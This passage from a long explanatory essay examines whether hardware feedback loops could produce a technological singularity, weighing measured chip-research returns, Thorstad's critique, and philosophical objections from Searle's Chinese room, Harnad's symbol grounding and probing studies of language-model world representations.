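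Sandberg asks why the resources (*N*) in this model should grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge (*W*). Better technology makes an economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. If *N* responded to *W* at all, Kurzweil's equations would produce an infinity too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between fields of research and through the wider economy. It finds that growth explodes if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

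Sandberg also answers the objection that infinite quantities are impossible. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain infinities too, and physicists take them to mark where the theories stop applying. A growth model can likewise describe events correctly for years and fail only near the end, so Kurzweil's argument from finite matter and energy rules out the last stretch of an explosive curve but not the earlier part.

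### How quickly chips have become harder to improve

The equations don't determine whether real research returns are above or below 1, but economists have measured them fairly directly for chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the steady growth of Moore's law with the research effort behind it. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, adjusted for the firms' other businesses, and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Maintaining the same doubling rate took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

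Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, while the 18-fold rise in effort amounts to about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of performance, well above the threshold of 1 for an explosion. The annual growth rates, 35% for transistor counts and 6.8% for effort, give about the same ratio.

Each doubling of transistor counts needed about 14% more work than the one before, so *k* was 1.14. In the series at the start of this section, the intervals become 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and the infinity arrives after 4.7 years instead of 4. Other ways of counting the research give somewhat different results, as the table shows. The last two columns follow from the rise in effort, assuming transistor counts doubled every two years.

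| Research counted by Bloom and colleagues | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Research returns (*r*) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.2 | 4.5 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 | 4.7 years |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 | 4.8 years |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 2.5 | 5.8 years |

The figure for Intel and AMD exaggerates the difficulty, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Even with this figure, *r* is well above 1. If the other assumptions of a closed loop held, the rising difficulty of chip research would delay the explosion by a couple of years at most.

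The same data explain why nobody has seen an explosion so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the amount of progress made each year rises when the technology improves by 1%. If the rise is more than 1%, progress accelerates without additional help. With a fixed human staff, the main estimate for chips implies a rise of about 0.8%, so growth would slowly fade. The industry prevented this by hiring. If the chips did all the research, chips that were 1% faster would also do 1% more research, and the total rise would be about 1.8%. Cunningham and colleagues stress that automating research is not enough if ideas become harder to find too quickly or some other input runs short. By their rough estimate, the feedback loop in today's AI development is still too weak to sustain itself.

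Research returns above 1 don't guarantee a fast explosion. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, uses default hardware values that imply an *r* of about 1.8. With these values, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%, while each doubling of chip efficiency slows later progress by about 5%. If better chips only meant more researchers, each doubling would take a little over 4% less time than the last. Starting from a two-year doubling time, the infinity would be about 47 years away. If better chips instead made the whole research process faster, it would be just over four years away.

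The gap is so wide because *GATE*'s defaults imply that extra researchers or money contribute very little when the work happens in parallel. Researchers may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how economists usually infer the strength of the loop from past growth rates. The resulting value of *r* shows whether a growing population of machine researchers would accelerate progress, but not how long the early doublings would take, so it can miss the delay these constraints could cause. The slower case deserves to be taken seriously because the growth in computing now comes mostly from more chips rather than faster ones.

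### How far the figure of five can be trusted

Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, but the loop depends on how fast a mind would run, and transistor counts and speed have diverged since clock rates stalled. They also assumed that Moore's law had held steady. If progress has slowed while research effort kept rising, returns are lower now than the average suggests. If transistor counts grew half as fast, for example, *r* would halve to about 2.5.

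Some of the progress in chips also came from research that Bloom and colleagues' figures leave out. They mention that a discovery in another branch of materials science may improve computer chips, which makes chip research look more productive than it is. In a closed hardware loop, this outside help would keep arriving at its old pace unless the other sciences sped up too. The 18-fold increase in research effort also includes spending on equipment and materials, and faster thinking doesn't make a furnace or a test rig work faster.

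The data also cover only an 18-fold rise in effort. Machine researchers whose speed kept doubling would exceed that after five doublings, so most of the explosion would take place under conditions that nobody has measured.

The main target of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is this sort of extrapolation. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines won't help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. He cites the 18-fold rise as a prime example of this growing difficulty, and adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

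That last step is weaker than it looks when applied to hardware, because the researchers' speed compounds along with the decline. After ten doublings at the historical rate, the next one would take nearly four times as much work as the first, but the researchers would be a thousand times as fast. Thorstad is arguing about a rise in general intelligence, which has no such convenient measure, and the argument may be stronger there. But diminishing returns would have to get much worse than they were between 1971 and 2014 to stop a hardware loop.

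Thorstad gives good reasons to think they will. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more densely makes heat harder to remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, also accepts that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits. *GATE* likewise includes a maximum efficiency for hardware.

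The disagreement is about how many doublings remain. If there are only three, the loop would run for three and a half years and leave computers eight times as fast, which would be impressive but well short of a singularity. Hutter thinks today's computers are extremely far from the best that physics allows. He and Thorstad can both be right, because Hutter is considering the best possible arrangement of matter, while Thorstad is considering the transistors that factories know how to make. Getting from those transistors to the physical limit would take new technologies of the kind that Solomonoff could only hope for.

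The history of human population is a warning about explosive curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that population growth fitted a curve that would reach infinity in 2026. Economists later suggested a mechanism much like the loop in this section, in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The population followed the curve closely for centuries but began to fall below it around 1970, and in 2026 there are a little over eight billion people. Richer people had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth, even though ideas had not run out. A feedback loop can fail at any of its links, and people in 1960 had little reason to expect this one to fail.

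### Faster minds and smarter minds

Everything so far concerns speed. Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, though he thinks they would work well together. He imagines machines that need two subjective years to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be a thousand times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If nothing intervened, speed and intelligence would still both pass every finite level within four years, because each generation would take half as long as the last and infinitely many would fit into that time.

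The 10% is much harder to justify than the doubling. Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion relies on the assumption that more intelligent designers are at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He supports this with the example of Alan Turing, who helped create the computer with design abilities that Chalmers considers only somewhat greater than an average person's. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of a field, when discoveries were easiest. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design anything similar.

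The hardware trend doesn't supply the missing evidence either. The number of transistors on the leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to that number, Thorstad observes, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Few people would say this happened, and it isn't clear what the claim would mean.

Yudkowsky agrees that speed is the less interesting half of the subject. In the essay that derives the infinity, he complains that considering only faster researchers avoids the difficult part of the problem. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a person does in one.

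Hutter doubts whether intelligence can grow without limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and a player who has found it can improve only by playing it faster. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer could work it out in practice. Hutter and the mathematician Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on their scale no agent can score above a fixed maximum. He leaves open the possibility of an explosion, because people may be very far below the maximum, and a tiny lead near the top might still decide who wins.

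Many AI programs make better decisions when they have more time to compute, so a faster machine can act more intelligently by a given deadline. Hutter points out that this benefit depends on what else speeds up. If a mind becomes faster while its surroundings stay the same, it can think longer about each observation, but it receives fewer observations for every hour of thought. At some point, further thought about the same evidence may improve its decisions very little.

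A mind that speeds up notices nothing if its surroundings speed up equally. If a simulated world suddenly ran a thousand times faster, its inhabitants could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would appear to slow down. Simulated chip engineers need access to the outside world because the chips they run on are there. If they ran 64 times as fast as our minds do, a test that takes a week would seem to them to last more than a year.

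## What the feedback loop assumes about thinking

Critics say the hardware-doubling argument ignores the time researchers spend waiting for tests because it rests on a mistaken view of thinking, the formality assumption, which holds that intelligence is nothing but formal symbol manipulation. If that were true, a chip engineer might believe she was thinking about silicon, but her mind would only be manipulating symbols, as a clerk manipulates digits.

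The idea that thought is computation comes from cognitive science. In *Semantic Engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) called it the most important theoretical hypothesis in psychology and explained what makes a process formal.

### Games that run at any speed

In Haugeland's account, a formal system is like a game, with tokens, a starting position and rules about which moves a player may make. In peg solitaire, for example, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. Nothing outside the game affects which moves are legal. Each peg is definitely either in a hole or out of it, and a player can check whether a move is legal in a finite number of steps.

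The material makes no difference either. Marbles would work as well as pegs, and so would helicopters if the board were big enough. Haugeland also describes a game in which a player moves 33 dominoes between two baskets. This game looks nothing like peg solitaire, but the two are essentially the same because every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other. On this account, a computer is a machine that plays such games by itself.

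Formal thinking would suit the hardware-doubling argument well because the rules of a formal system fix the order of the moves but not how long each takes. Research of this kind would therefore speed up exactly as the clerk's sums do.

Even so, an explosion wouldn't be guaranteed. Haugeland estimates that a chess player has about 32 legal options per turn, so each full move, one turn for each side, multiplies the possible continuations by about a thousand. A program that checked them all would need ten doublings of speed to look one full move further ahead in the same time. Good programs ignore most of the options. If they consider only three per turn, looking five full moves ahead involves 59,049 continuations instead of a quadrillion. But a formal problem can still get harder faster than computers get faster, so the returns to research matter whether or not thinking is formal symbol manipulation.

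### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The best-known scientific claim of this kind is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (Newell and Simon, 1976). Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defines such a system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger expressions. The machine also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions.

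They use "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be such a system. They compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and accept that evidence could show it is false.

The feedback loop does not require anything like the claim of necessity. If machines can do the research, it does not matter whether human brains work the same way. John McCarthy, creator of the programming language LISP, drew this distinction in notes for a review (1986) of a later book by Haugeland. He wrote that AI rests on the theory that "intelligent behavior can be realized computationally", and left it to psychologists and physiologists to find out how far human thought is digital. Hormones, for instance, might affect it in an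 analogue way.

Newell and Simon also don't fit the critics' description very well. They use the phrase "formal symbol manipulation" for an earlier period, when logicians such as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell turned logic into a game with meaningless tokens. In their own theory, a symbol can designate an object, meaning that a system with the symbol can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, an expression designates a furnace if it lets the system turn the furnace down or respond to its temperature.

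It is less clear how much this connects symbols to the world. Newell and Simon credit the invention of list processing in 1956 with bringing designation into computing, but the symbols in those programs pointed to other lists in the same computer's memory. That is much easier to arrange than connecting a symbol to a physical object such as a furnace.

The word "symbol" can also be defined very broadly. According to the encyclopaedia article *Physical symbol system*, the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau argued that if every digital signal counts as a symbol, the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that intelligence can be digitised. Today's neural networks are symbol systems in that weak sense. They consist largely of numbers with no meaning anyone can name, so although their success is good evidence of what computers can do, it gives little support to the idea that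 thinking consists of following rules for symbols.

### A computer that dreams

The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further in separating thought from the world. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) defends what he calls the formality condition, which holds that mental processes respond only to the form of mental representations, never to their meaning or truth. He compares the senses to "oracles" that write on a computer's tape. The computer responds only to the marks, so it would run the same way if a demon typed false ones.

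Solipsism is the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Fodor's version is "methodological" because he accepts that the world exists but recommends that psychologists study thinking without considering how thoughts relate to it. His example is a program by Terry Winograd that arranged imaginary blocks on request and answered questions about them. Winograd had set up the program's memory as if the blocks existed. Fodor calls the program a computer "which dreams that it's a robot".

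Fodor's picture of a mind without a world suits the critic's argument well, but he was proposing a way to study minds, not a way for minds to make discoveries. He accepted that when he thought about the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts, his thought was about Roberts because of how the two of them were situated in the world.

Even if all thinking is formal, research also requires accurate observations of the world. An engineer whose mind met the formality condition perfectly would reason just as smoothly from the wrong melting point for a metal, but her chip would fail. Her reasoning could continue without new observations, but it couldn't tell her what they would have shown.

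### Three premises

The criticism runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Premise A: thinking is nothing but formal symbol manipulation.
- Premise B: a computer with suitable inputs and outputs can do all the intellectual work of research.
- Premise C: results per year rise in proportion to computing speed.

Premise A, the formality assumption, supports the other two. If thinking is formal, a general-purpose computer with enough memory and the right program can imitate it. A formal process also takes half as long on a computer twice as fast, which makes premise C tempting. That may be why writers on the singularity often sound as if they accept A. But if B and C are true and research returns stay above 1, the loop accelerates whether or not A is true.

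Suppose purely formal reasoners design chips and then wait for a factory to make them. The first doubling takes two years, with 21 months of thinking and three months of manufacturing. Each doubling of chip speed halves the thinking time but leaves the manufacturing time unchanged. The next doublings take 13.5 months, 8.25 months and 5.6 months, and the intervals keep shrinking towards a minimum of three months. After four years the reasoners have completed three doublings and are working on the fourth, whereas under the original argument they would have completed infinitely many. A and B are true in this example, but C is false, and there is no singularity. Progress would still be very fast, with computing speed eventually growing about 16-fold a year.

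Suppose that A is false, and that good research depends on practised hands, a body and long familiarity with real materials. Suppose also that computers can control robots that have all three, and that the robots, their instruments and their factories speed up along with the chips. These robot researchers would finish each round of work in half the time of the last, and the loop would run as in the 1996 version.

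The long acceleration of human population growth is a partial historical example of such a feedback loop. The people in it had bodies and learned from the world around them, and growth accelerated regardless of whether their thinking was formal symbol manipulation.

### What the proponents assumed

Solomonoff expected the first human-level machines to match people in only a few fields. He wanted to begin with mathematics and science, "computer science in particular", where a machine can do much of the work with symbols alone. He thought machines that could process optical, radar and sound signals would help predict the weather and manage large projects, but he didn't make this ability a condition for research. He also thought a machine could come to understand the world better by reading electronic databases.

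Solomonoff's equations use an especially simple form of premise C, with numbers of researchers in place of speed, and leave out laboratories and factories. This fits poorly with his own account of past progress, because people had to make and test each new technology he credits, as well as think of it.

Hutter assumes that "everything in nature can be calculated by a Turing machine", an idealised computer with unlimited memory. This sounds much stronger than A. It covers furnaces and bodies as well as minds, so a simulated researcher could have a simulated laboratory. Hutter says the assumption simplifies his discussion but is seldom essential.

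Even if Hutter is right about nature, researchers may not know which calculation would reproduce it, or may lack the computing power to run it. Haugeland points out that an architect can simulate the shadows on a building because light follows a few simple rules, whereas a laboratory rat contains more molecules than the number of minicomputers that would fit in the volume of the Earth. Computers have improved vastly since he wrote that, but the obstacle remains for systems with many interacting parts. Hutter also expects new physics to be hard or impossible to discover inside a virtual world. His assumption therefore supports B but adds little support for C.

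Yudkowsky didn't mention hands or instruments in his 1996 lines, but in *Sustained Strong Recursion* he added robots that keep pace with the engineers' minds. The subjective time in his equation includes time spent "experimenting and building". He also assumes that the rest of the economy runs on the same chips, so customers and investors speed up too.

Yudkowsky also says that if sensors and hands limit the speed of progress, the equation should use their rate of improvement, measured in the time they spend working. If their speed doubled after every ten years of such work, the infinity would be about 14 years away instead of 2.9. If they never got faster, computers would go on improving at their old rate. He thus saw that premise C needs support, and he stipulated it. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but anyone who uses the argument as a forecast has to show that the real equipment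 would keep up.

Chalmers denies that his argument depends on intelligence being formal symbol manipulation. He writes that a singularity doesn't require AI to be a classical computational system, or even a computational one, and he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. In a 2012 reply to critics who object that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture, he says that his argument works just as well if "intelligence" means understanding, and that engineers can give an AI a body and a culture or simulate them.

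Chalmers roughly guesses that simulating the body and its interactions with its surroundings might take an extra century. This hardly affects his argument, because he claims only that superintelligence will arrive within centuries. A similar delay would invalidate a forecast like Moravec's or Kurzweil's, which bases its date on the price of computing.

### Where the objections apply

The objection from meaning is that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer. It threatens premise B only if the missing meaning makes the computer worse at research. Haugeland illustrates the difference with wine. One person might insist that no drink made from coal tar is wine, however it tastes, while another might say that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. Similarly, some critics say that a machine that behaves intelligently in every way would still understand nothing, and others say that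 no machine will ever behave that well. Haugeland thinks the second criticism is more likely to succeed. It is also the only one that affects the feedback loop, because a chip works equally well whether or not its designer understood it.

The objection from skill challenges premise B more directly. If researchers rely on abilities that come only from having a body and dealing with real things, a computer without those abilities will do some of the work badly or not at all. The objection from pace challenges premise C. Even if machines do all the intellectual work of research as well as people do, experiments and factories take time that faster thinking may not shorten.

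## The objection from meaning: symbols that stand for nothing

In April 1999 the philosopher John Searle applied the objection from meaning to the argument from Moore's law, in a review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He called the book "an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's Law". On Searle's reading, Kurzweil thinks more computing power will bring more intelligence because intelligence consists of finding the right formulas and applying them repeatedly until the problem is solved. Searle doesn't dispute the hardware forecast. He assumes for the sake of argument that computers will do everything Kurzweil says they will, but replies that this has no bearing on whether they think, because the symbols a computer manipulates mean nothing to it, however fast it runs.

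Searle's example is Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. Its programmers used symbols to represent pieces and moves, but the same symbols could have represented baseball plays or dance steps, and the machine would have run exactly the same way. Searle concludes that Deep Blue was not thinking about chess, or about anything else.

Kurzweil objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the growth of computing power was only a small part of his account. He considered computing power necessary but not sufficient, and expected engineers to learn how to organise it by studying the brain in microscopic detail. He also described human thought as the interaction of millions of chaotic processes, which does not sound like following formulas. But Searle's reading had some basis in Kurzweil's book, which refers to "unifying formulas that underlie intelligence".

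### The man in the room

The review relies on a thought experiment that *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) directed at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. The program answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

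Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first batch by shape. Then they pass in a third batch, with rules for choosing which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the first batch describes restaurants, the second is a story, the third is a list of questions, and the characters he hands back are answers. The English rules are the program. In time he gets so good at following them that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

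The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and to them his answers look equally good in both languages. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He is doing everything the computer does, so Searle argues that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the notes and the stored characters. Kurzweil gave a version of this reply in his letter, writing that the man is merely the central processing unit, and that he himself understands English although none of his neurons does. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The man would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

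John McCarthy disagrees with Searle in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. He agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but he thinks Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle's answer assumes that a person must share in any understanding that goes on inside his head, which McCarthy denies.

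The picture of one man with a rule book may also mislead. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, guesses that the man would need 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent conversation. At that rate, his speed would have to double about forty times before he could talk at a normal pace. Moravec would look for the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols across billions of notes. Neither he nor Searle thinks that speed turns symbols into meaning. Searle thinks the doublings would bring the man no closer to understanding Chinese, whereas Moravec thinks the understanding was in the notes from the start, only very slow.

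### A chip designer that understands nothing

Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. So even if his argument is sound, the machine he describes can do everything that a person who understands the language could do, and it would work perfectly well in the feedback loop.

Searle comes close to conceding this in the review, where he distinguishes two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, a pocket calculator has none, because it has no mental life. In what he calls the observer-relative sense, which is the only one the loop requires, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results, and he accepts that both the calculator and Deep Blue meet this standard.

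Chalmers bases his reply on the same point. He believes a machine with the right internal computational structure would have a mind, but he writes that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. If rooms like Searle's replaced the researchers in the 1996 series and designed chips equally well, the doublings would speed up just the same.

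Searle also accuses Kurzweil of confusing simulation with the real thing. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. Kurzweil responded that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest one. The objection is easier to answer for chip design because a designer, unlike a stomach, only has to produce a description, and a factory can work from a layout produced by a simulated designer.

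But Chalmers's reply only defines intelligence by performance, and doesn't show that a machine whose symbols mean nothing to it *could* perform at that level. Kurzweil's letter, criticizing Searle, says that a competent questioner would quickly unmask anything that didn't really understand human language. This implies that understanding affects what a machine can do. If so, and if machines can't get understanding from symbols alone, they will fail at some of the intellectual work of research, and premise B is false.

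### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), gives a reason to expect that kind of failure. A person trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads only to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it with great difficulty, much as cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks that someone with no first language could never do it, and that a purely symbolic machine is in that position. He suspected that this explained why symbolic AI had achieved so little.

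Defenders of symbolic AI, including Fodor, usually answered that the symbols would get their meaning once somebody connected the system to the world in the right way. Harnad objects that making this connection is almost the whole problem of cognition. A machine that uses the word "horse" has to recognise horses from any angle and tell them apart from mules and donkeys.

He proposes that the symbols should rest on layers that aren't symbolic. The lowest layer consists of copies of sensory input, which let a machine judge how alike two views are. Above it, learned detectors pick out the features that separate, say, horses from anything they might be confused with. The names of such categories are the first grounded symbols, and the machine can learn many others from descriptions that use them. For example, a learner who can recognise horses and stripes can find out from a single sentence what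 a zebra looks like. So a machine wouldn't need to see everything it reasons about, as long as it had seen enough to ground the words in the definitions.

Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors, and he did not count them as symbol systems, because their parts don't combine by formal rules. Today's language models are neural networks, so by his definition they aren't symbol systems either. But a model that learns only from text is in much the same position as the person with the dictionary, since its only evidence about any word is other words. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints built into human language that show up only in very large amounts of it.

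### Recovering a board from a list of moves

If the dictionary learner's position were hopeless, a network trained only on symbols would learn nothing about what they stood for. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model on 20 million game records, each a list of squares such as C4 and H6. They didn't give it the rules or any information about the board. On new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

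The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about the state of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. So Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output showed a changed disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves suited the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions when judged against the altered board. The method worked even on positions that no legal game could reach. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the network represents discs as "mine"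 and "yours" rather than black and white, which makes the board much easier to read. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support in other models, including Llama-2 and Mistral.

A network can therefore build a working model of a board from symbols alone. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because it is a formal game, like Haugeland's peg solitaire, and the list of moves completely determines the position. The written record of chip research doesn't fully determine what an untried material will do.

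### A map made of words

Geography is closer to the real problem, because texts show roughly, but not exactly, where places are. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places into the Llama-2 language models and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used in training the probe. They concluded that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

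They also saw a possible flaw. If a model stored only which country each place was in, the probe could learn where the countries were and supply the map itself. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training, its predictions got much worse but were still clearly better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried to make the same map without a language model. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. A second version used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which differ for places that share a name. The table compares both versions with the smallest Llama-2 model.

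| What the probe reads | Variation explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km |
| Internal activity of Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km |

Word associations thus contain a surprising amount of geography. For example, the names of places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while those of places further west are closer to the names of American universities. Much of the language model's lead comes from getting the country right. A predictor given only each place's country would explain at least 96% of the variation, and the model orders places within countries poorly.

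One of Barenholtz's results fits the idea that Llama-2 has an internal map better than the idea that it has only a list of countries. After he removed all the information about countries from the model's activity, a new probe could still order places within a country from north to south, with a correlation of 0.55. Also removing what the word vectors could account for only reduced the correlation to 0.46. Barenholtz claims only that a probe's success doesn't distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model.

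This dispute matters less to Chalmers's reply than it may seem, because Llama-2 got its information about the real Earth from text whether it has a map or a mass of associations. The blurring is more of a concern, because research often depends on the details that word associations leave vague. But Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and its errors don't show how much a larger model could learn from the same sort of evidence.

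### Orbits without gravity

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a useful distinction between a map, which records a fixed arrangement; an orrery, which shows how the arrangement changes over time; and a simulator, which includes the physical laws behind the changes. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can show where Mars will be next year but not what would happen if Mars were twice as heavy. Someone designing a new chip needs more than a map or an orrery, because the chip doesn't exist yet and the designer constantly has to ask what would happen if something were different.

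*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines a network that had learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers gave it a small amount of new information and found that the way it extrapolated didn't tend to follow Newton's mechanics. When they had it predict the forces on the planets, the formula that best fitted its predictions was nonsense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of the orbits, and Newton, who explained them. The network didn't learn the forces even from training sets of 20 billion tokens, and this second paper looks for the cause in its inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some kinds of pattern more readily than others.

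The lack of a force law has practical drawbacks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models that extrapolate in line with the true structure also do better when researchers adapt them to new tasks that depend on that structure. A machine could therefore predict familiar cases very well and still be a poor researcher.

Missing grounding doesn't explain this, though, because the network's data were the positions of planets, not words about them. Kepler worked from observations of the sky and didn't find the law of gravity either, so more contact with the world doesn't necessarily lead from a good description to the right explanation.

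### Borrowed meaning

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a lack of senses shows in language models' word ratings. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used, such as how exciting a word is, or how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. They checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another.

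On seven scales with no direct link to a particular sense or movement, the models showed no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons. That fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for body movements, and GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, accounted for all six. Models with visual training also agreed better with people on visual qualities.

Harnad's theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern may not reflect a fixed limit. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, from 2026, cites a later experiment in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' judgments. Perhaps the models had learned more about the senses from text than their first answers showed. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the experiment, that people also learn a lot about the senses from words.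 Xu and colleagues themselves mention studies of people born with little or no sight, who can represent colours much as sighted people do.

One philosophical argument for grounding through text starts from names. On a widely held view, people who never met Cleopatra can refer to her by name because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to people who did. A language model learns the name from the same writers, so perhaps its word refers to her too. Harnad would answer that this sort of meaning is parasitic on the meanings in people's heads, like the meaning of the words in a book. That may be right, but borrowed meaning can still be good enough to work with, as it is for historians, whose knowledge of Cleopatra is also all second-hand.

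Harnad and Searle disagree about whether images can help give a machine's symbols meaning. On Harnad's account, a machine that learns to sort pictures of horses has a causal connection between the animal and its name, which is where grounding starts. Searle had already considered a robot with a television camera in 1980. He answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside wouldn't know where they came from. If Searle is right, no kind of input could produce understanding, however much it improved the machine's work. Of the two objections, only Harnad's therefore leads to a prediction about how well machines will do research.

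The 2023 paper *Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests testing such predictions by comparing systems that have grounding with systems that don't. If researchers find no measurable difference, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand.

The meaning a model gets from human writing covers only what people already know. A model can learn about silicon from text because thousands of people have measured silicon and written down the results, but it can't learn this way about the behaviour of a material that nobody has made. To use such a material, machine researchers would need instrument readings as well as text. Those readings would connect their symbols to the material directly rather than through human writing.

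## The objection from bodies and surroundings

Instrument readings are useful only to a researcher who can tell which of them matter. An engineer who sees an odd reading may suspect the furnace, the sample or a cleaner who moved a cable overnight, and she rarely forms these suspicions by working through a list of rules. According to the objection from skill, people have this ability because they have bodies and grow up in a culture. If that is right, a faster processor won't give a machine the same ability.

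*The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (2017) applies a version of this objection to calculations of how fast a machine could think. The writer Sam Harris had suggested that a superintelligent machine could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, which would mean thinking about a million times as fast as a person. The paper objects that scientists also have to make observations, and to design and build the tools for making them. It accuses believers in the singularity of considering logic apart from the experience, emotions and purposes that accompany it in people. But the paper admits that its list of what machines lack, which runs from curiosity to humour, is subjective, and Hubert Dreyfus was more precise about what would go wrong.

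### Knowing what matters

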